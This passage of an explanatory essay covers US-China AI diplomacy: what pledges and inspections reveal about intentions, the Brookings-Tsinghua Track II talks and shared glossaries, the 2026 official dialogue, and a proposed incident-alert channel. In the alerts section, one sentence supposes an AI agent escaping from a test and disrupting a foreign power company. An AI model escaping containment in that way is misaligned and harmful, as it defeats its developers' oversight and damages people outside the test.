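Such a pledge reveals little about intentions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance the rival is aggressive. A peaceful rival would make the pledge 95 percent of the time and an aggressive one 90 percent, so the pledge lowers the estimate only to 29 percent. A peaceful rival would accept inspections 40 percent of the time and an aggressive one 5 percent. Accepting them would lower the estimate to 5 percent, while refusing would raise it only to 40 percent, because many peaceful states would refuse too.

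The pledge may still be useful. Two governments that both fear an accidental war can use it to agree on rules for their own forces without either having to believe the other is peaceful.

### Fourteen rounds of unofficial talks

In a Track II dialogue, scholars and former officials from rival countries discuss subjects their governments find hard to discuss directly. The Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026). Colin Kahl, who led the American side, said in a discussion published by Brookings (2025) that the delegations meet in person in third countries.

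Much of the American and Chinese teams' work has been on vocabulary. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains parallel definitions by American and Chinese experts. The teams added nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) describes how the teams worked at a meeting in Munich. They proposed 20 terms for risks, and each side then wrote its own definitions of nine. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, told China Daily that comparing definitions helped the teams map where their "risk perceptions actually diverge".

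Agreeing on definitions could prevent some mistakes, such as taking Washington's new name for AI, "super intelligence", as news of a breakthrough. But two governments can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means and still disagree about why each is building one. In a joint text from another unofficial dialogue, published by the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025), both sides acknowledged that each government's recent measures had "proven difficult to assess in terms of strategic goals and drivers".

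No public evidence shows that the Brookings-Tsinghua talks changed either government's estimate of the other's intentions. The evidence that they reduced misunderstanding comes from the participants, who have reason to value their own work. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua writes that many experts on both sides have similar concerns about where AI is heading. They may have had those concerns before they met, since people who worry about AI accidents are more likely to join a dialogue about them. The organizers could learn more by asking delegates to privately write down their estimates of the other government's aims before and after each round, and asking similar experts who did not attend to do the same.

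Landau-Wells's results suggest that American and Chinese experts who both fear losing control of AI should find each other's worries fairly easy to grasp. The results also suggest that chip controls are a harder subject, because one side considers them a protection and the other a threat.

### The official channel

The two governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new official dialogue. Its first session was held in September as part of the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed that month that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents, but that the talks left out chip export controls.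 Within a week, the leaders had agreed to set up a channel for incidents and hold another round in November (*Urgent*, Xinhua bulletin).

Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the governments expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week after Bessent's speech, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

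The contents of an alert would largely determine whether anyone believed it. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and disrupts a Chinese power company. A message calling this an accident proves little, because an attacker would send the same message. The message is much more convincing if it arrives before the Chinese have noticed the damage and includes the technical details they need to stop it, because an attacker who sent those details would be giving up the attack.

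### Can a rival exploit dialogue?

Hawks object that talks can help an adversary in ways that a friendly delegation may not notice. For example, experts may reveal how to build something while discussing how to make it safe. To limit this risk, IAPS, a research institute that studies AI policy, selected topics for unofficial talks such as lessons from regulation and general practices for assessing models. Comparing tests of advanced models, as Bessent proposed, could be riskier, because a detailed test for a dangerous ability may show a developer what to aim for.

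In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argued in July 2026 that AI talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a good answer to Americans who think only Beijing would benefit. But Chinese officials could expect to learn about American vulnerabilities in the same way, and a hawk in either capital could cite the argument as proof that the other side joins the talks to spy.

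Hawks also worry that a hostile state will use talks to win trust it can abuse later. The laboratory game supports this worry, because hostile players cooperated most often when the first round was worth little. A government gives up even less by attending a meeting, so neither Washington nor Beijing should treat the other's attendance as a sign of peaceful aims.

However, a rival gains little from being wrongly trusted unless the other side gives something up as a result. Washington issued its rule on remote access three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said afterward that American laboratories still had to keep their lead. The danger would grow if officials began delaying necessary precautions to keep the talks going. They could reduce it by asking Beijing questions whose answers they can check later. For example, they could ask which kinds of incidents Beijing would report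 and how quickly, then compare the answers with what it does when an incident occurs.
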